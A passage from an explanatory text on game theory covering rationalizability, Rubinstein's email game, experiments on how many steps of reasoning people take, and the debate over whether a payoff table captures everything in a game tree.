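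Brandl and Brandt prove that the same is true of almost all two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, and in all the smaller games within it, the two conditions select exactly the actions that the players take with positive probability in the unique equilibrium.

Rationalizability lets a player justify each action with a different belief, whereas the rationality condition requires one belief for all of them. We can see the difference by adding a safe action to Matching Pennies. The table shows what player 1 wins from player 2:

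| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails | Player 2: Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Player 1: Safe** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every action here is rationalizable. Player 1 can choose heads because she expects heads, which player 2 might choose because he expects tails, which she might choose because she expects tails, and so on in a cycle. But no single belief makes both heads and tails best for her, because they are equally good only if she thinks player 2 is equally likely to show either side, and then Safe is better than both. The rationality condition and inheritance together leave only Safe for each player, and both playing Safe is the unique equilibrium.

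If we weaken the rationality condition so that each action can be justified by its own belief, the largest solution that also satisfies inheritance is the set of rationalizable actions. Inheritance can therefore replace common knowledge of rationality, which Bernheim and Pearce assumed.

It also has to be justified. Brandl and Brandt interpret it as a mutual understanding that judgments of plausibility survive the removal of implausible actions. The players no longer need to know that their opponent is rational, but they still need to share this understanding. The conditions also don't determine how often a player should use each plausible action, so in Matching Pennies they don't give the probability of one half.

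The result is weaker outside games of pure conflict. In the game where players get 1 for matching on B and 2 for matching on C, the conditions allow three solutions, one for each equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt also give a game with four rows and three columns that has a unique equilibrium but no solution that meets both conditions. With three or more players, they would need further assumptions, as Aumann and Brandenburger did, to make the players' beliefs agree.

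### Is a forecast enough?

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player in a game played once doesn't need any of this. She needs only to judge how likely each of her opponent's actions is. Her views about his payoffs, his rationality or his opinion of her affect her choice only through these probabilities. Row, for example, needs to know only whether she gives R a probability above or below 1/3.

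Harsanyi replied in the same year that this throws away essential information. When players are rational and expect one another to be, their forecasts should reflect this, and he thought the central problem of game theory was to work out how. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker later took a position between the two. He agreed that other people's actions are facts about an uncertain world, like the weather, and that games need no special concept of rationality. But he thought that other people's utilities, together with beliefs about their rationality, help us predict what they will do.

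Kadane and Larkey are right about how a player uses a forecast, but they leave open where the forecast comes from. NewCleaner's 50% guess about a price war was a poor forecast because it ignored OldCleaner's payoffs. Their objection is more persuasive when a player has better evidence than the rival's payoffs. A shopkeeper with ten years of records on a rival's prices may learn little from thinking about what the rival believes she believes.

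### Almost common knowledge

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that many layers of knowledge can have a very different effect from common knowledge. In his email game, two players each choose A or B, and their payoffs depend on whether times are ordinary or special. These numbers fit his assumptions:

| Ordinary times (probability 0.8) | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 2 | 1, −3 |
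| **Player 1: B** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Special times (probability 0.2) | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0, 0 | 1, −3 |
| **Player 1: B** | −3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both players would like to choose B together in special times, but a player who chooses B alone gets a low payoff. Only player 1 learns whether times are special. If they are, her computer automatically emails player 2's computer, which replies. Her computer confirms the reply, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

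Every message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. After the first, both players know that times are special. After the second, player 1 knows that player 2 knows, and after the third, player 2 knows that she knows this. On average the computers send a hundred messages before one gets lost. If it were common knowledge that times are special, both choosing B would be an equilibrium. In the email game, the reasoning goes as follows:

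- If player 1's computer sent nothing, times are ordinary. A strictly dominates B, so she chooses A.
- If player 2's computer sent nothing, either times are ordinary or the first message got lost. He thinks the chance of ordinary times is over 99%, and player 1 chooses A in ordinary times, so he chooses A.
- If player 1's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The message had to survive before the reply could get lost, so the first possibility is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/1.99, or about 0.503. In that case player 2 chooses A. B is therefore worth at most 0.503 × (−3) + 0.497 × 2, or about −0.51, while A never pays less than 0. She chooses A.
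- If player 2's computer sent one message and heard nothing back, he faces the same odds and chooses A.

The argument continues for every number, so in the only equilibrium, both players always choose A. In special times they get 0 instead of 2, even if their screens show fifty messages each. Rubinstein found this paradoxical, because he could hardly imagine a person who saw 17 on the screen and still refused to choose B.

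The email game is less puzzling if we measure closeness to common knowledge by probabilities instead of layers of knowledge. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. The players in the email game never reach this for any p much above one half, because each always thinks their own last message is slightly more likely than not to have been lost.

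A single public announcement works much better. Suppose a loudspeaker announces special times, and each player independently has a 1% chance of not hearing it. A player who hears it is 99% sure that the other did too. If each player plans to choose B after hearing it and A otherwise, a player who hears it expects 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−3) = 1.95 from B and only 0.99 from A. A player who hears nothing is over 99% sure that times are ordinary and does best with A. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, and both players choose B in about 98% of special times.

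## Do people reason the way the model assumes?

Row and Column needed three rounds of deletion to reach (U, M), and the argument in the email game takes one step for each message. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to find out how many such steps people take when they play for money.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to the target, two-thirds of the average, wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and 66.7 weakly dominates every higher guess. If everybody works this out, the target can't exceed 44.4. If everybody also expects the others to work it out, it can't exceed 29.6. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely rules out every number except 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium.

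For *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran ten sessions of this game with 15 to 18 people in each, 166 in all. The target was two-thirds of the average in four sessions, one-half in three others, and four-thirds in the remaining three. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round.

In the first round, the average guess was 37 when the target was two-thirds of the average and 27 when it was one-half. Nobody in these sessions chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. People weren't guessing at random either, since 10% of the guesses in the two-thirds sessions were above 67, and random guessing would have put a third of them there.

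The guesses bunched around certain numbers. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 33 (two-thirds of 50), which is one step of reasoning. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, which is two steps, and a third step leads to 15. When the target is half the average, the same steps lead to 25, 12.5 and 6.25. In both kinds of session, almost half the guesses were close to the number for one or two steps, and no more than 10% were at three steps or beyond.

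The four-thirds sessions suggest that people weren't deleting dominated numbers at all. That game has no dominated numbers to delete, yet the median guess was 66, close to 50 × 4/3. Nagel's subjects seem to have begun with a rough idea of what the others would guess and adjusted it once or twice.

The winning target in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, so a player who chose the equilibrium number, 0, would have lost, while the many who guessed around 22 did nearly as well as possible. The results therefore don't show that players reasoned badly. The model's assumption about beliefs failed, because few players expected everyone else to reason all the way to 0, and in fact not everyone did.

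Repetition moved the groups towards equilibrium. In one of the one-half sessions, the median guess fell from 17 to 7, then 3, then 2. In the four-thirds sessions, where everyone choosing 100 is also an equilibrium, 68% chose 100 in the last round. But there was little sign that people were taking more steps of reasoning. The most common number of steps, counted from the previous round's average, was still two. Nagel found that a simpler rule fits better. In 73% of cases, players who had not won changed how far they went below the previous average in the direction that would have helped them the last time. Such adjustments can move a group towards an equilibrium even if nobody in it is reasoning towards one.

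### Cannot, or does not expect others to

A person who guesses 22 may be unable to think a third step ahead, or she may be able to think ten steps ahead but expect the others to take only one. Her choice therefore gives a lower limit on her ability but no upper limit. In many games she may also want something besides money. The experimenter sees only her choice, and can often explain it by changing the assumptions about her payoffs, her reasoning or her beliefs.

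Ring games separate some of these explanations. Each player's payoff depends on her own action and that of one neighbour, and one player in the ring has a strictly dominant action. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, explain the idea with two players. These are player 2's payoffs:

| | Player 1: A | Player 1: B | Player 1: C | Player 1: D |
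|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: a** | 8 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| **Player 2: b** | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| **Player 2: c** | 15 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| **Player 2: d** | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

Player 2 plays two games. Her payoffs are the ones in this table both times, but player 1's payoffs change, so that A is player 1's dominant action in the first game and D is in the second. If player 2 is sure that player 1 is rational, she chooses b in the first game, which earns her 16, and a in the second, which earns her 18. If she ignores player 1's payoffs, she has no reason to change her action between the games.

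With four players in the ring, someone further from the dominant action has to predict a neighbour who is also making a prediction. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, had each subject make eight decisions, covering every position in two such games. She classified the subjects as follows:

| | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Rational | 93% |
| Rational, and believe that others are rational | 71% |
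| Also believe that others believe this | 44% |
| Also hold the next layer of belief | 22% |

Nearly everyone passed the test of rationality, and about a quarter to a half of those remaining failed at each further layer. In Row and Column's game, Row's argument for choosing U requires the layer in the second line of this table, and Column's argument for choosing M requires the layer in the third. If the same shares applied to this game, fewer than half of the people in Column's position would reach M by that argument.

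We still can't tell from these figures whether people stop because they can't reason further or because they doubt one another. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 will take the dominant action with probability 0.8, and will otherwise pick an action because it offers a chance of winning 6, player 1's lucky number. That action is C in the first game and A in the second. In the first game, d is worth 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 to player 2 and b is worth 13.2, so she chooses d. In the second game she chooses a. Player 2 changed her action because player 1's payoffs changed, so she must have been thinking about player 1, even though she isn't certain that player 1 is rational.

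Friedenberg and Kneeland found patterns of this kind in at least 60% of their subjects. Limited ability can't fully explain why these people depart from common belief in rationality. The choices of 88% of the subjects fit a model in which each player thinks the others are either rational or following a rule of thumb, such as going for the highest possible payoff.

A more direct approach is to control what players believe about their opponents. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) had 293 students in Taiwan play ring games and two-person guessing games against computers that the students knew to be fully rational. The students also played against choices that other people had made earlier. In both cases the students' decisions didn't affect anyone else's earnings, so generosity can't explain the results.

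In the ring position with a dominant action, over 97% of students chose it, whether they faced people or computers. Equilibrium choices were 10 to 15 percentage points more common against computers than against people in the other ring positions, and 13 to 16 points more common in the guessing games. Doubts about other people therefore account for part of the gap between equilibrium and behaviour. But about 70% of the students still fell short of the third order of rationality when they had no reason for such doubts, so limits on reasoning also contribute to the gap.

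There is little evidence that the number of steps people reason through is a fixed trait. Against the computers, 38% of the students reached the same order in both kinds of game, compared with the 33% that Chen and colleagues would expect if the two orders were unrelated. Against human choices, 41% did, compared with an expected 40%. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can distort the order an experimenter infers. Chen and colleagues cite that team's finding of a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in guessing games.

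### A number that should not matter

In the traveller's dilemma, an airline has lost identical items belonging to two travellers. Each traveller separately claims a value for the item. The airline pays both the lower claim, but adds a reward R for the traveller who made it and deducts R from the other. If the claims are equal, it pays each traveller that amount.

Suppose claims can be any whole number of cents from 80 to 200. If both travellers claim 200 and R is 5, either could claim 199 instead and receive 204. The same undercutting works at every level above 80 whenever R is above 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 80.

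Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt tested this game in 1999 with values of R from 5 to 80 cents. According to Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), claims were far above the equilibrium when R was low and converged to it when R was high. By the later rounds, the average claim was close to 200 at the lowest R and 80 at the highest.

A little doubt about the other traveller is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose you are choosing between claiming 199 and 80, and you think the other traveller will claim 200 with probability q and 80 otherwise. Compared with claiming 80, claiming 199 earns you 119 more if the other claims 200 and R less if the other claims 80. Claiming 199 is therefore better if q is above 4% when R is 5, or above 40% when R is 80. A rational person who isn't quite sure of the other can claim a lot when R is small, so the assumption that fails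 is again certainty about other people.

That account requires the travellers to think about each other's incentives, and they may do little of this. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca gave the two travellers separate values of R and varied them independently. The change in a player's own R accounted for the whole effect of changing both. Raising the other player's R did lower claims when the player's own R was low, so people didn't ignore it entirely. Still, much of the pattern could come from people being more careful when their own mistakes cost more.

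### Passing the money

The centipede game gives two players turns at taking the larger of two pots of money. Caltech's magazine describes the best-known experiment on it in Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), with players called Rita and Bruce. The pots start at 40 and 10 cents and double whenever someone passes:

| | Rita gets | Bruce gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Rita takes at move 1** | $0.40 | $0.10 |
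| **Bruce takes at move 2** | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| **Rita takes at move 3** | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| **Bruce takes at move 4** | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| **Nobody takes** | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, Bruce gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. Rita foresees this and takes at move 3, Bruce foresees that and takes at move 2, and so Rita takes 40 cents at move 1. This reasoning is called backward induction. To reason this way, Rita must know that Bruce knows she is rational, and that he knows that she knows he is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for a similar game. Longer games require more layers of such knowledge.

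McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that people rarely followed the equilibrium, in which the first player takes the money at once. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, the first player did so in only 1% of six-move games and 7% of four-move games. When the payoffs were higher, the figure was 15%. Of the 138 students, only one took the money at every opportunity, and nine always passed. Players became more likely to take the money as the pots grew. One player earned $75, while a player who followed the equilibrium would have earned about $7.

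Passing can be sensible before the last move. If Rita passes at move 1, she ends up with 20 cents if Bruce takes and can get at least $1.60 if he doesn't. She expects to gain by passing if she thinks the chance that he will pass is above 1/7, and the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3. At the last move, nobody chooses after Bruce, so no belief about Rita can justify his passing. If he passes, he must have made a mistake or care about something other than his own money.

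McKelvey and Palfrey first questioned the payoffs. If players think there is a small chance of meeting an altruist, who wants both people to do well, even a selfish player has a reason to pass early and take later. On this account, players can be perfectly rational but lack complete information about one another's payoffs. A model with a few altruists and some random errors fitted the data well.

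A second experiment undermined the altruism explanation. The two pots started equal, and each pass made them less equal without changing their total. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game, but the first player passed in more than half of the games. Most of those games then ended quickly. Altruism may explain some of the passing when the pots grow, but there must be another cause too.

Experimenters can learn more by asking players what they expect. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, found that people maximised their earnings, given their own stated beliefs, less often when the pots grew, as in the ordinary centipede, than when the total was fixed. They also expected others to maximise less often. Both their choices and their beliefs about others therefore depart further from the model when the pots grow. However, Friedenberg and Kneeland point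 out that questions about what others believe may prompt people to reason further than they otherwise would.

Calford and Chakraborty studied a social dilemma in which players move in sequence, and saw the equilibrium less than 5% of the time, even though most of their subjects were self-interested, rational at higher orders and accurate about what others would do. Calford and Chakraborty attribute this to a mismatch between people's beliefs about others' choices and their beliefs about others' beliefs.

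### Chess players

If limited foresight causes the passing, chess players should pass less than other people. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that they do. At chess tournaments, 69% of the players who moved first took the money immediately, including every grandmaster among them. In the laboratory, chess players were more likely to take it immediately against one another than against students, and students came closer to equilibrium when they faced chess players. Since a player's skill doesn't change with the opponent, these differences suggest that much of the effect comes from what players believe about each other.

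Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reached a conflicting result in 2011. Their chess players almost never took the money at the first move. The players also played Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each turn can add from 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent has to leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning makes 80 a winning total, then 70, and so on down to 10. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did well in Race to 100 were no more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

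The race is a much cleaner test of ability because a player who reaches 90 wins however well the opponent plays, and neither player has a reason to be generous. In the centipede, even a player who reasons well should pass if she thinks the other is likely enough to pass. The results of Levitt, List and Sadoff therefore don't show that chess players are bad at backward induction, and those of Palacios-Huerta and Volij don't show that skill alone produces equilibrium. The two groups of chess players may simply have expected different things of their opponents, but we can't confirm that from their moves.

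### Keeping the game and changing the players

Economists have responded to these experiments with other models of behaviour. The main ones keep the tuple (N, (Aᵢ), (uᵢ)) and change how the players choose their actions.

In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses in some simple way, such as at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. This is the pattern of 50, 33 and 22 in Nagel's game. The players still maximise, but their beliefs about the others are usually wrong. The modeller has to decide what level 0 does, and the predictions can depend heavily on that decision. Kneeland's orders of rationality avoid this problem because they don't require a particular assumption about how irrational players behave.

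In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be spread across all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, rather than all at the level just below. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. With that average, a level-2 player in the two-thirds game thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects their average guess to be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7 rather than 22.2. The winning target in Nagel's sessions was about 25.

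Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey developed, drops exact maximisation instead. Players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Everyone also has correct beliefs about how often the others make them. In the usual version, the probability that player i chooses action a is

e^(λUᵢ(a)) divided by the sum of e^(λUᵢ(b)) over all of i's actions b,

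where Uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff from a, and λ measures how sensitive players are to differences in payoffs. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fink is always worth 1 more than Quiet, so a suspect finks with probability 73% if λ is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

In this model, R matters in the traveller's dilemma because claiming too much costs a player little when R is 5 and much more when it is 80. According to Engineering & Science, the model also matched both centipede experiments without assuming that any players were altruists. A player who knows that others make mistakes has a reason to pass early in the game, because the other player may pass too. But the modeller has to estimate λ from behaviour, since it can't be read from the payoff table. The model is therefore more convincing if a value estimated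 from one game also predicts play in another.

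## Does the table keep everything that matters about the order of play?

Most of the theorems and models described so far apply to payoff tables, even when the players move one after another. Using a table for such a game assumes that converting the game tree into a table loses nothing important. Game theorists have argued about this assumption since the 1960s.

### Plans made in advance

Suppose OldCleaner's owner will set his price on Thursday, after he sees whether NewCleaner has signed a lease. On Monday he can decide what he would charge in each case. His preferences will be the same on Thursday, and his plan covers everything he might have learned by then, so he gains nothing by waiting. If every player can plan like this, a game played in turns is no different from one in which everyone picks a plan at the same time, and the table of plans describes it completely.

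A short calculation supports the argument. Take any information set h of one player, and let P(h) be the probability that play reaches it. The player's expected payoff from a plan is

P(h) × (expected payoff if play reaches h) + (1 − P(h)) × (expected payoff if it doesn't).

The plan's action at h can affect only the expected payoff after h is reached. If P(h) is above zero, a plan that maximises the total must therefore contain a best action at h, given what the player will do later. *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (Battigalli, 2026) treats it as well known that if a player thinks the others might use any of their strategies, the best plan on Monday is also best at every point it lets the player reach.

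The argument doesn't cover the case where P(h) is zero. What happens at h then doesn't affect the total, so the best plan on Monday may include an instruction that would be terrible to follow on Thursday.

### A threat that costs nothing until someone tests it

One equilibrium of the Dry Cleaners table includes an instruction of this kind. OldCleaner plans to charge a low price if NewCleaner enters and a high price otherwise, so NewCleaner stays out. After entry, the low price gives OldCleaner a payoff of −68, in thousands of dollars, and the high price gives it 82. If NewCleaner enters with probability e, the plan therefore earns 150e less on average than always charging the high price. The threat costs OldCleaner nothing if NewCleaner is certain to stay out and an average of $1,500 if e is 1%, but carrying it out after entry costs $150,000.

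In 1965 Selten proposed a stricter definition of equilibrium that excludes such threats. A subgame is a part of a tree that starts at a single node, contains everything that can follow, and doesn't split any information set. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players wouldn't reach by following it. With perfect information we can find such a profile by backward induction. OldCleaner does best with the high price whether or not NewCleaner enters, so NewCleaner enters. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, NewCleaner enters and OldCleaner plays "always high".

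Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit Selten with discovering that two irrational expectations can make each other look rational. NewCleaner stays out because it expects a price war, and OldCleaner can plan a price war at no cost because it expects NewCleaner to stay out.

A defender of the table can reply that we can reject this equilibrium without the tree. "Always high" does better than "low only after entry" if NewCleaner enters and equally well if NewCleaner stays out, so "always high" weakly dominates the threat. It also weakly dominates "high only after entry" and strictly dominates "always low". Once we delete these three plans, NewCleaner faces only "always high" and enters.

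The reply works here, but Hillas and Kohlberg give games where one round of deletion isn't enough. In the first, player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of (2, 5), with hers listed first. If she goes on, player 2 can either end the game at (0, 0) or give the move back to her. She then chooses between (4, 1) and (−1, −1).

| | Player 2: end the game | Player 2: hand back |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
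| **Go on, then choose 4 and 1** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Go on, then choose the loss** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Player 1 will stop if she believes that player 2 would end the game. That threat is empty, like OldCleaner's, because player 2 gets 1 by handing back to a sensible player and 0 by ending the game. Yet "hand back" doesn't weakly dominate "end the game", because ending the game protects him if player 1 would choose the loss. It does so only after we delete the bottom row, which "stop" strictly dominates. This kind of repeated deletion gave different answers in the Iteration Path Game, depending on where we started.

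In another of their games, deletion doesn't help. Player 1 can stop, in which case she gets 5 and player 2 gets 4. If she goes on, she picks U or D, and player 2 picks L, C or R without seeing which she picked.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **Go on, U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **Go on, D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

No strategy in this table dominates another, even weakly. Stopping is a best response if player 2 would toss a coin between L and C, because U is then worth 4 to player 1 and D is worth 3.5. But that coin toss isn't part of any equilibrium of the game they would play if she went on. The only equilibria of that game are worth 8, 7 and 6 to her, so subgame perfection requires her to go on, although dominance does not.

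### Should players still trust each other after a mistake?

Backward induction also has critics, because it requires players to expect rational behaviour in every part of the tree, even parts they can reach only if someone has already acted irrationally. Suppose player 1 can take 3 at once or go on and get at most 2. If she goes on, player 2 can end the game, for 1 each, or let her choose between 2 each and nothing for either. Under backward induction, he lets her choose because he expects her to pick 2 each. But she has just given up 3 for at most 2, so he might reasonably doubt that she will.

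Hillas and Kohlberg report several attacks along these lines from the late 1980s and 1990s. They answer that player 2's doubts make no difference in this game, because player 1 should take the 3 whatever he would do. They admit that this answer is less convincing in the game where stopping gives player 1 a payoff of 2. Going on in that game might bring her 4, so we can't call it a mistake until we have settled what player 2 would do next.

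OldCleaner's threat is easier to assess. No firm moves after OldCleaner sets its price, so OldCleaner can see that a price war would lose money without judging whether NewCleaner is rational. The critics' objection therefore weakens the argument for long chains of backward induction, such as those in the centipede game, much more than it weakens the argument against this threat.

### Four ways to redraw a tree

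The full table often contains duplicates, such as the two identical rows for staying out when NewCleaner has the option of quitting later. Merging such rows or columns gives the reduced normal form. In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger define it by keeping one strategy from each group of equivalent strategies. Two of a player's strategies are equivalent if they give every player the same payoffs, whatever the others do. Some theorists also remove a strategy whose payoffs match those of a mixture of the player's other strategies, since a player who can randomise doesn't need it.

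Trees that look quite different can have the same reduced normal form. Thompson (1952), in *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, found four simple changes that can turn any such tree into any other, as long as there are no chance moves:

- **Interchange of moves.** If two players choose without seeing each other's choice, either can come first in the tree.
- **Coalescing of moves.** If a player makes two decisions in a row and learns nothing in between, we can merge them. Instead of first deciding to enter and then choosing between a large shop and a small one, NewCleaner chooses among a large shop, a small shop and staying out.
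- **Addition of a superfluous move.** We can give a player a choice that affects nothing, placed in an information set with a choice that does matter, so that the player can't tell which of the two it is.
- **Inflation and deflation.** If all that separates two groups of a player's nodes is a different earlier move of her own, we can join them into one information set or split them again. Her plan tells her which move she made.

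Each change can also run in reverse. According to *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens later added a fifth change for games with chance moves. It replaces a final move by Nature with the players' expected payoffs, as we did in the Dry Cleaners Game when we averaged over recession and normal times.

Elmes and Reny (1994) argued in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games* that one of these changes, inflation and deflation, can alter the strategic features of a game. For example, joining information sets can make a player with perfect recall forget what she did. They showed that this change is unnecessary if the players have perfect recall, because two of the other three changes and a modified version of the third are enough to turn any such finite tree into its reduced normal form.

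### The case for treating the trees as one game

In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens argued that such changes leave the decision problem the same. In their view, how a game is drawn shouldn't matter to rational players, so a good theory should give the same answer for every tree with the same reduced normal form.

Subgame perfection fails this test, as a simpler version of the Dry Cleaners Game shows. Suppose OldCleaner automatically keeps its high price if NewCleaner stays out, so OldCleaner has a decision to make only after entry:

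| | OldCleaner: low price | OldCleaner: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | −118, −68 | 82, 82 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 282 | 0, 282 |

OldCleaner's decision after entry is a subgame, and charging the low price there isn't an equilibrium, so Selten's definition rules out the threat. This changes if we add a superfluous move, in which OldCleaner writes a price on a form without knowing whether NewCleaner has entered, and the price is used only if it has. The table stays the same, but OldCleaner's two nodes now form one information set, so no subgame starts after entry. It is now a subgame-perfect equilibrium for NewCleaner to stay out and OldCleaner to choose the low price, because the whole game is the only subgame.

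Kohlberg and Mertens's view implies that a rational owner of OldCleaner would fill in the form the same way even though he can no longer see NewCleaner's entry before he chooses a price. The price counts only if NewCleaner has entered, so he should choose it as if he knew that NewCleaner had.

If the tree is irrelevant, however, we need another way to exclude empty threats. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted to keep backward induction, and a result that Eric van Damme published in 1984 offers a way to do so from the table alone. It uses Roger Myerson's 1978 idea of a proper equilibrium. Suppose players make small mistakes, but each chooses a worse strategy at most ε times as often as a better one, where ε is a tiny number. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such play as ε shrinks to zero.

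In the game where player 1 can stop for 2, suppose player 2 is almost certain to end the game if she goes on, but has a small chance of handing the move back by mistake. Planning to choose the loss is then worse for player 1 than planning to choose the 4, so the first plan is at most ε times as likely as the second. If player 1 goes on, player 2 can then be nearly sure that she will choose the 4. Handing back gives him almost 1 rather than 0, so he hands back. Player 1 should therefore go on, as backward induction requires. This argument uses only the table, and it rules out the threat that survived the first round of deletion.

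Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a table always gives a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table. Sequential equilibrium extends backward induction to trees where players may not know exactly where they are. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger accept that this result supports the view that the normal form is sufficient. The empty threat that started the dispute is therefore weak evidence against the table. It shows that Nash equilibrium is too permissive, but we can correct that with or without a tree.

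### Finding the tree inside the table

Another defence of the table is that it retains much of the tree's structure. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993) look for places in a table where a player can decide as if she knew the others had chosen from some subset of their strategies. They call the underlying property strategic independence.

The two tables for the original Dry Cleaners Game illustrate this. When OldCleaner sees whether NewCleaner has entered, it has four plans. For any two of them, it also has a plan that follows the first after entry and the second otherwise. For example, combining "always high" and "always low" in this way gives "high only after entry". OldCleaner can therefore choose its response to entry without restricting what it does if NewCleaner stays out. When it can't see the entry decision, it has only two plans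 and can't combine them. The tables alone therefore show that OldCleaner can respond to entry in the first case but not the second.

We can find a subgame in the same way. In the game with columns L, C and R, player 2's choice makes no difference in the top row, so he can choose as if he knew player 1 had gone on. The lower two rows then form their own game. Swinkels and colleagues use such structures to define counterparts of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium entirely within the reduced normal form, and show that these counterparts are closely related to the originals.

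We can tell from these structures that a player can choose as if she had certain knowledge, but not whether she will actually have it. OldCleaner's decision after entry and the price form have the same table, so this method can't distinguish between them. Some tables also have no corresponding tree in which the players have all the knowledge they could act on. *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (1994), by the same economists, gives a condition for such a tree to exist and a procedure for constructing one when it does.

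Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that the way back to a tree can be blocked altogether if we write outcomes in the cells instead of payoffs. Their example is a short centipede game, which has the same shape as a Dry Cleaners Game in which NewCleaner can quit. NewCleaner enters or stays out. If it stays out, the game ends. If it enters, OldCleaner sets its price, and after a low price NewCleaner decides whether to quit. The two plans that begin with staying out merge into one, which gives this reduced form:

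| | OldCleaner: high price | OldCleaner: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | no entry | no entry |
| **Enter, and quit if the price is low** | shared market | entry and exit |
| **Enter, and stay if the price is low** | shared market | price war |

No tree has exactly this table as its full normal form. If one did, OldCleaner would have two strategies and NewCleaner three, so each firm would have just one decision, since a second decision would give it at least four strategies. The tree would also have exactly four end points, one for each outcome. If NewCleaner moved first, two of its three options would have to end the game immediately, and the third would lead to OldCleaner's choice of price. Two rows of the table would then each contain a single outcome, but only the top row does. If OldCleaner moved first, one of its prices would have to end the game immediately, so one column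 would contain a single outcome, but neither column does.

We could let NewCleaner choose at the start between staying out, entering with a plan to quit, and entering with a plan to stay, without letting OldCleaner see which plan an entrant has chosen. That tree has five end points because the firms can now share the market in two ways. If both firms are indifferent between these two ways, the payoff table is correct, but Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger regard this as a coincidence of preferences, unrelated to the structure of the original game.

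Their result matters to anyone who wants to use a reduced table to work out what happens at each step of the game, because they would also need a record of which strategies had been merged. The result doesn't show that rational players would choose differently in the tree and in the table, so it doesn't refute Kohlberg and Mertens's main claim.

### How many times does a random player see the same option?

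The claim that the table keeps everything that matters is harder to defend when players are not fully rational. In 2024 Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey adapted the cognitive hierarchy model, whose level-0 players choose at random, to game trees. They found that its predictions could differ between a game tree and its reduced normal form.

Battigalli explains why with an example. Player 1 can take a safe option, worth 2 to each player, or trust player 2. If she trusts him, he makes two decisions in a row, each with two options. Both players get 7 if he makes the right choice both times and 0 if he doesn't.

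A level-1 player 1 thinks that player 2 chooses at random. If he does so at each of his two decisions, he is right both times with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Trusting him is then worth 7/4 to her, less than the 2 she gets from the safe option, so she takes the safe option. If his two decisions are merged into one, he has three options, because a wrong first choice ends the game. If he picks each with probability 1/3, trusting him is worth 7/3, more than 2, so she trusts him. A rational player 2 would choose correctly in both versions.

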